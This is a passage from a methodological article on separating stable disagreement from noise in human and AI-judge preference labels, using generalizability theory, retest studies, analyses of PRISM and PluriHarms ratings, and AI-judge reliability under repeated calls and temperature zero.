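Setting the observed mean squares equal to these expectations and solving gives the estimates. The estimate of stable disagreement, for instance, is [MS(ir) − MS(e)]/nₒ. With two occasions, the invented study would have an MS(ir) of about 1.95 and an MS(e) of about 0.75, so the estimate would be (1.95 − 0.75)/2 = 0.60. With one occasion, there is no separate MS(e) to subtract.

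The subtraction sometimes produces a negative variance estimate, usually because the true component is near zero and the sample is small. Analysts normally report it as zero. A large negative estimate probably means that something in the design violates the model.

A mixed model estimates the same seven components by finding the values that make the observed labels most likely. It handles incomplete data better and is the usual choice when some raters have labelled more than others. Stanford AIMS Lab also describes a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each component and so shows when the data can't determine one. Huebner, Skar and Huang work through a crossed design with the same seven-part structure in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, using scores that two raters gave 419 Norwegian pupils' texts on eight scales. They have published their data and R code,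 which an evaluator could adapt by using items in place of pupils and occasions in place of scales.

Two disagreement rates also provide a check that needs no software: how often raters disagree with themselves across two occasions, and how often different raters disagree on the same item. For choices coded 1 and 0, subtracting the self-disagreement rate from the between-rater rate and halving the result estimates σ²(r) + σ²(ir). The labels compared between raters should also come from different occasions. Otherwise, anything that changed everyone's view of an item between sessions would raise the self-disagreement rate but not the between-rater rate, and the estimate would be too small.

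### Bare choices and graded labels

When raters record only a choice, the variance of a label depends on its mean. Stanford AIMS Lab accounts for this by giving each combination of rater and item its own probability, P, that the label is 1. The variance of P across items and raters splits into item, rater and item-by-rater components, and the residual is the average of P(1 − P). In the first town, P is always 1 or 0, so the residual is zero. In the second town, the residual is the entire variance of 0.24.

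Slips affect the stable component too. If people in the first town press the wrong key one time in ten, P becomes 0.9 for 60 of them and 0.1 for the other 40. The residual rises from zero to 0.09, and stable disagreement falls from 0.24 to 0.15 even though nobody's preferences have changed. Careful labels can therefore show more stable disagreement than careless labels from the same people.

The alternative is to model the log-odds of each choice, where effects add up without this interference. But people who never change their minds have infinite log-odds, so the first town has no finite variance on that scale, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the distribution the analyst assumes. Variance components on the probability scale are easier to connect with the labels people gave. They depend on the mix of items, however, so analysts should compare two groups of raters on the same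 pairs.

Graded labels fit the original model more directly. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, treating the grades as evenly spaced numbers is usually defensible with five or more roughly even categories. If some raters avoid the extremes, a threshold model is better. It assumes an underlying strength of preference and estimates where each rater draws the line between "slightly better" and "much better", so that differences in how raters use the scale aren't counted as differences of opinion.

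### Missing cells and fixed facets

Few projects can afford to have every rater label every item twice. A mixed model can work with missing labels as long as several raters share items and at least some raters label some items again. The model can't separate stable disagreement from rater severity if every item has its own raters, or from differences between items if every rater has their own items.

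Saravanan and colleagues envisage single labels for most of the data and repeated labels for a smaller calibration set. That set should be a random sample of the items. An evaluator who repeats only the disputed pairs will estimate the components for those pairs and can infer little from them about the whole dataset. Missing labels are harder to deal with when raters choose which pairs to skip. If they skip the pairs they find difficult, the remaining labels will make them look more consistent than they are, and no estimator can correct this without a model of why they skipped.

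The model above treats every facet as random, meaning that its levels are a sample from a larger population. A facet is fixed when the study already includes every level of interest. Huebner and colleagues ask whether their eight scales are a complete account of good writing or a sample of possible scales. Treating the scales as fixed moves the pupil-by-scale component, divided by eight, out of the error and into the target variance, because the results no longer need to generalize to other scales.

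Raters of preference labels are usually treated as a random sample, since the evaluator wants results that also apply to people who were never hired. A hospital that defines good advice as whatever its own three senior doctors prefer is an exception. The lasting differences among those doctors help define the right answer instead of counting as error, so the same labels have a higher estimated reliability. That higher estimate no longer applies if the hospital replaces one of the doctors.

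### Response order and memory

A rater's bias toward one side of the screen can look like either stable disagreement or noise, depending on whether the order of the responses changes between occasions. Suppose a rater always picks the response on the left without reading either one. If both occasions use the same order, this rater makes the same choice each time and seems to hold firm views. If the second occasion reverses the order, the rater contradicts themselves on every pair and seems to choose at random.

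To detect position bias, the evaluator can have each rater judge a random half of the pairs again in the same order and the other half in reverse order. A rater who agrees with themselves much more often on pairs repeated in the same order has a position bias. The model can then include order as a fixed facet with two levels, with an average effect across raters and a separate effect for each rater. Reversing every pair on the second occasion would make the effect of order impossible to distinguish from the effect of the occasion. The bias can be large enough to matter. When Anand had AI judges compare chatbots in both orders, a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

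Raters' memory of their earlier answers is harder to remove. The identification results of Saravanan and colleagues and of Aiyer and Shao assume that a person's repeated labels are independent given their lasting preferences. A rater who remembers an earlier answer and copies it breaks this assumption. If people in the second town copy a quarter of their answers, retest agreement rises from 52% to 64%, and a quarter of the noise will look like stable disagreement. In the invented graded study, the same rate of copying would raise the estimate for stable disagreement from 0.60 to about 0.79. Gölz and colleagues allow for the extreme case, in which a user's repeated answers are perfectly correlated and the repeats add no information.

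A long gap filled with other items makes raters less likely to repeat their earlier labels from memory, but it also gives them more time to change their minds for good reasons. The evaluator can vary the gap and compare agreement. If agreement drops sharply between an hour and a week, then stays level between a week and a month, memory probably explains the higher agreement after an hour. Raters should not see their previous labels, and asking them at the end which pairs they recognized takes little effort. Stored answers cause an equivalent problem for AI judges. In Anand's study, a gateway at first returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeated calls, which made the judges' noise look like zero.

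### What one occasion hides

If the evaluator in the invented study had collected labels on only one occasion, the item-by-rater component of 0.60 and the residual of 0.75 would have merged into a single figure of 1.35. Of that figure, 44% (0.60/1.35) is stable disagreement that would recur if the same people labelled the same pairs next month, though many reports would call the whole figure noise.

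The item component would also absorb the 0.05 for item-by-occasion and appear as 1.05, and the rater component would absorb the 0.05 for rater-by-occasion and rise from 0.05 to 0.10. The evaluator could not detect this from the data. A study with no stable disagreement and a residual of 1.35 could produce the same one-occasion results.

### Predicting how other designs would perform

Once a G study has estimated the components, a D study uses them to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet. For the average judgment, the target variance is σ²(i), the real differences between items. If the same raters label every item, so that severity cancels out, the error variance is:

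σ²(ir)/nᵣ + σ²(io)/nₒ + σ²(e)/(nᵣnₒ)

If three raters each label once, the error variance is 0.60/3 + 0.05 + 0.75/3 = 0.50. The generalizability coefficient, which is target variance divided by the sum of target and error variance, is then 1.00/1.50 = 0.67.

When the target is a person's own judgment, its variance includes stable disagreement and severity, for a total of 1.00 + 0.05 + 0.60 = 1.65. The error variance is the within-rater noise of 0.85 divided by the number of occasions.

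| Target and design | Labels per item | Target variance | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judgment, three raters once | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Average judgment, the same three raters twice | 6 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Average judgment, six raters once | 6 | 1.00 | 0.275 | 0.78 |
| One person's own judgment, one occasion | 1 | 1.65 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| One person's own judgment, two occasions | 2 | 1.65 | 0.425 | 0.80 |

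Six labels per item estimate the average better when six people each label once than when three people each label twice. Adding raters reduces the effect of both stable disagreement and noise, while having the same three people label again doesn't correct for the possibility that they are unusual. However often those three label, the coefficient can't rise above 1.00/1.20 = 0.83. Seven raters labelling once would reach 0.80, and 23 would reach 0.90.

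An evaluator who wants only the average, collected in one session, has little need for repeat labels. A one-occasion study would predict 0.70 for three raters, close to the correct 0.67. But an evaluator who treated the whole 1.35 from that study as noise would overestimate the benefit of repeat labelling, predicting 0.82 instead of 0.74 for three raters labelling twice.

The result is reversed when the aim is to estimate one person's own judgment. Having Ruth label on a second occasion raises the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.80, but adding labels from a hundred other people leaves it at 0.66, because they don't reduce Ruth's own inconsistency. Other people's labels can still improve a guess about Ruth indirectly. Tian and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads twice. If two tosses of every other coin suggest that nearly all of them are fair, this one is probably fair too. Similarly,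 a statistical model can pull an extreme label from Ruth toward what most people said. This reduces the error on average, but it also makes her look more like everyone else, which can hide an unusual view she really does hold.

On one occasion, the labels that different raters give the same item have a variance of 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 1.45. Only 0.65 of this is lasting, so the variance of single labels overstates the spread of opinion by a factor of more than two. The covariance between each rater's two labels estimates this lasting part directly, but imprecisely for any one item. Even if 100 raters each labelled an item twice, the 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.96.

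The coefficient also depends on who labels which items. If each item went to a different set of three raters, severity would no longer cancel, and the coefficient for the average would fall slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. For the hospital with its fixed panel of three doctors, a third of the 0.60 would count as target variance and the error would fall to 0.30, so the same three labels would give a coefficient of 1.20/1.50 = 0.80.

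When a study compares chatbots, the object of measurement is the chatbot instead of the item, and the prompts become another facet. The error then includes the chatbot-by-rater component divided by the number of raters, and adding prompts doesn't reduce that term. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. The study would have needed 27 annotators to reach a coefficient of 0.80, and no number of sentences would have been enough with only three.

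### How large the pilot must be

The precision of the estimates depends on how many raters and items the pilot includes. With 10 raters, 100 items and two occasions (2,000 labels), the invented study would estimate stable disagreement as 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.70. The stable share of the merged 1.35 would lie between roughly 39% and 50%. That is precise enough to rule out that the disagreement is all noise, and it is enough for most D studies. With three raters, the interval for stable disagreement would widen to about 0.39 to 0.81.

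Severity is much harder to estimate because it rests on one average per rater. Even if those averages contained no other error, the 95% interval for the variance between raters would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 39 times the estimate with three raters, from about half to 3.3 times with 10, and from 0.6 to 1.8 times with 30. Studies with very few human raters are still common. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* estimated variance components for essay scores from 30 writers, two human raters and seven AI raters, but two people provide almost no information about how much raters in general differ in severity.

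The same problem affects any variance component estimated from a small number of units. Anand used about 350,000 judgments but only 42 chatbot configurations, and the interval for the variance between configurations was wider than the estimate itself. When money is short, adding raters is therefore usually better than adding items. Having 20 raters label 50 items twice costs the same as having 10 raters label 100 items twice. Both designs estimate stable disagreement with about the same precision, but the first includes twice as many people.

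Ten raters is a reasonable minimum for a pilot study of stable disagreement, but 20 to 30 are better if rater severity matters or the raters come from a varied population. A study of several groups needs about that many in each group. Two occasions are enough for these studies. They give almost no information about σ²(o), but it cancels out of most comparisons.

The intervals above also assume that stable disagreement is about equally large for every rater. A real panel may include one person with very unusual tastes, and the estimate then depends on whether that person happened to be hired. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the model Claude 3 Haiku ranked third when all three annotators were included, first when one was left out and last when a different one was left out. A bootstrap that resamples whole raters, each with all of their labels, gives more realistic intervals because it accounts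 for the panel having been able to include other people. Three raters are too few to resample usefully, so an evaluator with a panel that small should report the results with each rater left out in turn.

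## How stable people's preference labels are

To separate stable disagreement from noise, at least two raters must each label the same pairs on more than one occasion. Hardly any published preference data meets that condition. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) retested hate-speech labels and noted that most annotation work assumes labels are stable over time. The systematic review in *Consistency is Key* found that researchers working with language data rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. Most of the evidence on label stability therefore comes from small retests and accidental repeats in datasets.

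### Asking the same people again

The most direct retest of preference labels is very small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like chatbot responses that use stored personal information. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which used their personal details. They answered on a five-point scale that ran from one response being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so for 74% of the pairs where their first preference had been strong (34 of 46) and 59% where it had been slight (17 of 29).

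Some of the remaining 32% may not be reversals, since a person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" also failed to repeat the choice. With 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because only ten people made them. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although Boerstler and colleagues found the same pattern in choices between kidney patients. Because of the gap, the researchers who ran the retest trained and tested their model only on strong preferences. The retest can't show whether disagreement between people is stable, because each person judged responses to their own questions and no two people labelled the same pair.

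Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured how often people agreed with themselves and with one another. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computing course to judge 720 pairs of responses from a dataset released by Anthropic, with two annotators per pair. Each annotator scored the responses separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between them directly. The researchers converted the separate scores into a preference for one response, the other or neither. A person's two preferences matched 60% of the time, only slightly more often than the direct choices of two different people, which matched 59% of the time. The difference is clearer in weighted kappa, which penalizes a reversal more than a move to "no preference". It was 0.50 for the same person and 0.40 for different people.

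These figures are hard to compare because the format changed. Some pairs may look different to everyone when the responses appear side by side, which would lower people's agreement with themselves across formats but not the agreement between two people using the same format. The gap of 0.10 therefore probably understates the lasting differences between people. If kappa roughly measures a share of the variance, these differences account for at least a tenth of it.

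Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that only about a quarter of the pairs that sharply divided annotators in one format did so in the other. They conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous in themselves. But with two annotators per pair, one careless label can make a pair look sharply disputed, so noise would also produce a small overlap.

People can be much steadier when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different annotators agreed only moderately on similarity in meaning (rank correlation 0.45) and more on similarity in form (0.69). Much of their disagreement about meaning therefore probably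 comes from lasting differences in how they judge similarity.

Expertise doesn't guarantee stable labels. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven plot functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments began in much the same places each time (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels agreed poorly (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had invented the labelling scheme. One expert's readings of myths are weak evidence about preference labels in general, but the same person was fairly stable on one part of the task and unstable on another, so an estimate of human noise from one task may not apply to the next.

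### Large changes in PRISM and PluriHarms

The largest analysis of repeats in preference data uses ratings collected for other purposes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether people have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched two datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

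Both figures include differences that a perfectly consistent person could produce. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same response to the same prompt. In the other 71, the person had scored two different responses and may have liked one better. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. With a wider pool of similar prompts, about 55% of pairs were inconsistent.

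The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a much more graphic version. A consistent rater could easily score them 15 points apart.

In each of the other three pairs, the prompts make the same request in different words, which is a fairer test. On these, 71% of people's ratings differed by no more than 15 points, 12% by 16 to 30 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

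Even here, some of the changes are not noise. The average harm score for the reactor request fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed, so many people must have reacted to the wording in the same way. Under generalizability theory, the two versions would count as different items. The two versions of a question about finding security flaws in software had almost the same average, 48 and 49, yet 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points. Those changes largely cancelled out, as noise would. But some people may always distrust a user who claims to be a student, and only repeating the question with identical wording could show whether their reactions last.

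### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at cases in PRISM where someone rated the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 where the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. They read each case and sorted it into one of four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
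| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words received 47 and 1 |
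| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection received 63 and 85 |

The term "non-attitude" comes from political science. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway.

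The percentages in the table describe large changes of rating, not shares of all preference labels. A person who gave the greeting 80 both times would not appear in the table. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, and acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

The categories also depend on the researchers' view of what people can have preferences about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to score such exchanges differently. But people in PRISM rate responses as part of a conversation, and someone might score a polite "You're welcome" lower after a string of unhelpful answers. Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, so these cases give little support to Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that unstable responses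 are especially common in judgments about values.

### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors don't cancel out, because the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient. They sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

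This ratio compares scores for different prompts, so a rater can have a high ratio without being inconsistent. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about drugs, while another gives 10 to a question about safe doses and 90 to a request for a smuggling route. The second rater will tend to have a higher ratio and a lower average harm score, but might give the same scores next month. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect a stable disagreement between people who object to a whole subject and people who judge each request separately.

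The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, that filtering out the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Their filter removed the half of the raters whose ratio was above the median. They counted 17 changed verdicts using only the more consistent half and 11 using only the less consistent half. Some prompts are so close to the threshold that almost any change of raters could reverse the verdict. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many reversals are related to inconsistency. If the ratio partly measures moral outlook, the filter also removes people with a legitimate view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

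They also tested whether a developer could identify inconsistent raters in advance. Age, gender, race, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 raters. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between raters. So if the ratio does measure inconsistency, inconsistency depends much more on the theme than on the rater.

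### Objections to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that better statistical models could handle these problems, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability. They argue that the four categories need different treatment. A score from someone with no opinion should carry little or no weight, while a score that depends on context may still be useful. This argument is convincing where researchers can tell the categories apart. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to a systematic lean toward leniency, but that argument relies on the doubtful ratio.

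Carelessness is unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies, though it is a simpler explanation. The inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and they varied with the content and wording of the prompts. Carelessness could still explain some of the cases the researchers call non-attitudes, because a person can pass an attention check and then rush through a prompt that is only a greeting.

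Errors average out over many labels only if they have no common direction, which weakens the objection that averaging already makes the usual methods work well enough. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or how much they affect finished models. They also accept that human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on other kinds of training.

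Repeating items to check raters' consistency adds little to the cost of labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. To estimate each rater's consistency, they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

### Signs of lasting differences

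Some researchers have looked for lasting differences without asking anyone to label the same item again. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose only one label in 83% of responses, so most of the disagreement came from people who each gave a clear answer. This makes random guessing less likely, but the same person could still give a different answer a week later.

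*Diverging Preferences* traces most disagreement in its two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to individual tastes. Besides length, the causes included formatting (20% of divided pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2), unclear prompts (20% and 22%), taste in creative writing (14% and 22%) and how technical the response was (10% in both). In 20% of MultiPref's divided pairs, both responses refused the request but in different ways.

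The researchers identified these causes by reading the pairs, and their classifications agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Nearly any two responses differ in length or formatting, so the percentages would be more informative next to the same figures for pairs on which annotators agreed. The researchers had no repeat labels, so they couldn't tell whether the apparent tastes were stable.

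Counting divided pairs can't settle the question either. Suppose four raters have identical preferences, but each chooses the other response at random 15% of the time. They would repeat their own choices about three-quarters of the time, about as often as the ten people in the three-day retest did when their preferences were strong. They would also split on 48% of pairs. In MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, raters split on 39%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, but it shows that noise alone could produce that much disagreement.

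Better evidence comes from the pairs where at least one annotator strongly preferred one response and at least one strongly preferred the other, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Two nearly equal responses would seldom produce strong preferences in both directions. The researchers also tested whether reward models could tell these pairs from those on which people agreed. They measured the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one, so guessing would score 0.50. Standard reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49, and the researchers' own models, which predict a range of scores for each response, scored 0.58 to 0.65. The content of the responses therefore gives some indication of whether people will disagree, which it wouldn't if the disagreements were mistakes spread evenly across the pairs.

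An AI judge's choices in the same paper showed little sign of these splits. In MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it did so in 57% of the divided pairs and 65% of the agreed ones. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn a clear preference for compliance where people were divided.

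### Responses that hide people's differences

People can show that they disagree only if the responses differ in ways they disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three responses covered a range of values, for example from traditional and religious to secular. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

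In every country, people's choices covered a wide range of values, so nationality was a poor guide to what an individual would prefer. Some of that spread must be noise, because each person's score on a value dimension was an average of only about seven choices, assuming the prompts were evenly divided between the two main dimensions. On the 0-to-1 scale used, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 even if everyone had picked at random among the three value positions. Comparing each person's choices on one half of the prompts with those on the other half would show how much of the spread reflects a consistent outlook.

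The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers generated sets of four responses from a model in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets included a traditional response.

Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, and all four responses offer secular comfort. A religious rater and an atheist may choose the same one for its warmth or brevity, so the labels don't record their stable disagreement about religion. If the responses are also nearly equal in quality, each rater will choose less consistently. The two raters can therefore appear both more alike and noisier than if one response had mentioned faith.

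To solve this, the researchers asked a single model for four responses that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. They then trained models on each kind of set, using an AI judge to label the responses according to a chosen value. Models trained on the usual responses hardly moved toward that value, while those trained on the more varied responses beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled both kinds of set, so the difference came from the responses, not the rater.

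The resulting Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare many people's preferences on the same choices. But its deliberately varied responses will tend to produce more disagreement than the responses users normally see. To predict disagreement about an actual chatbot's answers, an evaluator should estimate it from a sample of those answers.

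### Moods and fatigue that raters share

Adding raters doesn't remove an error that all of them make at the same time. Suppose a labelling team works long shifts, and by evening everyone is tired and prefers shorter responses. A hundred evening labels will then show a strong preference for brevity that the same people might not have had in the morning.

In the crossed model, this is an item-by-occasion effect, because it changes the labels only for pairs that differ in length. Adding occasions reduces its contribution to the error, but adding raters does not. In the invented study, this component was 0.05, so the generalizability coefficient for a single session could not exceed 1.00/1.05 = 0.95, however many people took part. If the component were 0.25, the limit would be 0.80.

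Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how such effects could influence a trained model. If a proportion f of labels comes from raters who are stressed or otherwise in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability changes by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%.

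Training can enlarge a small shift like this. In their idealized model, a change from 50% to 53% raises the favoured response's reward advantage by 0.12. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of producing that response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shared conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between their labels. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 20.9, so their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters (1,000 / 20.9). An analyst who overlooked this would report margins of error less than a quarter of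 the correct size.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. Most of the evidence that labelling work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation, where people look at violent or abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether preferences drift during a session or after raters see many distressing prompts. If no drift remains after accounting for topics, models and changes in the instructions, their hypothesis becomes less plausible.

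Analysts can also misread the effect of a shared state in a retest. If the tired team labels the pairs again the following evening, its preference for brevity will probably return and look like a lasting consensus. If the second session is in the morning, each person will contradict some of their own labels, which may look like individual inconsistency. An analyst can detect the shared effect by checking whether most raters changed their minds in the same direction on the same pairs. Collecting each pair's labels on different days and at different times of day also keeps the result from depending on one evening when the team was tired.

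## Putting AI judges through the same study

An AI judge doesn't get tired, but its labels depend on things that have no close match in a person, such as the model version and the wording of its instructions. The crossed design still works once an evaluator has decided what counts as the rater and what counts as the occasion. It also costs far less than with people. Sunkavalli's audit of AI essay marking used 110,571 calls and cost about $460, so every judge could mark every essay three times.

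### What counts as a rater

The simplest design treats each model as a rater and each repeated call as an occasion. A new version of a model should then count as a new rater. In Sunkavalli's audit, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. All five version changes in the audit shifted scores by more than chance could explain. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays. The provider cut off access to one judge halfway through the study.

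A reworded prompt is harder to classify. If two prompts are meant to give the same instruction, any difference between their labels is error, and wording is a separate facet. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires such prompts to keep the same task, rubric, answer format and scoring method. But an evaluator who tells a judge to answer as a retired nurse who values candour wants the labels to change, so personas should be classified with the raters.

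A repeated call counts as a second occasion only in a weak sense, because it goes to an unchanged model, often seconds after the first call, while people in a retest may wait months. In the study of Sumerian myths, the labels from three AI models matched their own earlier labels (kappas of 0.50 to 0.85) much better than the expert's did. But the expert's readings were months apart, and Shvets treats the two results as different kinds of reliability. The closest AI equivalent to asking a person again a year later is to call whichever version the provider offers by then.

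| Facet | What varies | What happens if the study holds it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The model, its version or its persona | The judge's own pattern looks like real differences between items |
| Call | Identical requests, sent again | Call-to-call noise merges with the judge-by-item component |
| Wording | Prompts that give the same instruction in different words | The effect of one wording looks like the judge's opinion |
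| Response order | Which response comes first | Position bias looks like a preference for one response |

### One judge, called many times

Suppose an evaluator calls one AI judge several times to grade each of a few hundred pairs. The variance between pairs that is consistent across calls is 1.50, and the variance between calls on the same pair is 0.10. The generalizability coefficient is 1.50/(1.50 + 0.10) = 0.94, which looks excellent.

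The 1.50 combines two sources of variance that this design can't separate. One is variation between pairs in how strongly judges in general would favour the first response. The other is variation specific to this judge, which perhaps favours bulleted answers more than other judges do. In the notation of the crossed model, the study estimates σ²(i) + σ²(ir) as a single number. If other judges would reproduce the whole 1.50, the coefficient of 0.94 is right. If they would reproduce only 0.90 and the other 0.60 is specific to this judge, the coefficient for estimating the average judgment is 0.90/1.60 = 0.56.

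Calling the same judge more times makes this worse, because it raises the evaluator's confidence much more than it raises the reliability. With ten calls per pair, the reported coefficient rises to 0.99, but the coefficient for the average judgment rises only from 0.56 to 0.60. Calling ten different judges once each would raise that second coefficient to 0.93.

The 0.94 correctly measures how well one call predicts this AI judge's own settled view. The comparable figure for one person in the invented human study is 0.66. Comparing 0.94 with the 0.67 for the average of three people would count the AI judge's private opinions as signal and the people's as error.

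Other reliability statistics have the same problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.72% of the points wrong, nearly always by crediting a point the answer hadn't made. KR-20, a standard index of how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, the index ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A team that reported 0.52 as the judge's reliability would mostly be describing its own set of answers. Zhu concludes that any claim about a judge requires either correct labels for comparison or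 a study that varies the scorer.

### What temperature zero hides

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls the randomness in a language model's choice of each next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. In the example above, the call-to-call variance would fall from 0.10 to nearly zero, and the coefficient would rise to about 1.00.

Messing points out that this conceals the model's uncertainty without reducing it. A judge that gives the blunt response a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% will both choose it every time. If the judge reasons in writing before it answers, an early word can also commit it to an argument that it often would not have made.

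Rewording the prompt can reveal the hidden uncertainty. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge chooses the blunt response 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another with the same meaning. With choices coded 1 and 0, the labels have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.24 comes from differences between calls with the same wording and 0.01 from differences between wordings. At temperature zero, the judge always chooses the blunt response under the first wording and never under the second. The variance is still 0.25, but all of it now comes from the wording, so an evaluator who uses a single prompt would see the judge make the same choice every time.

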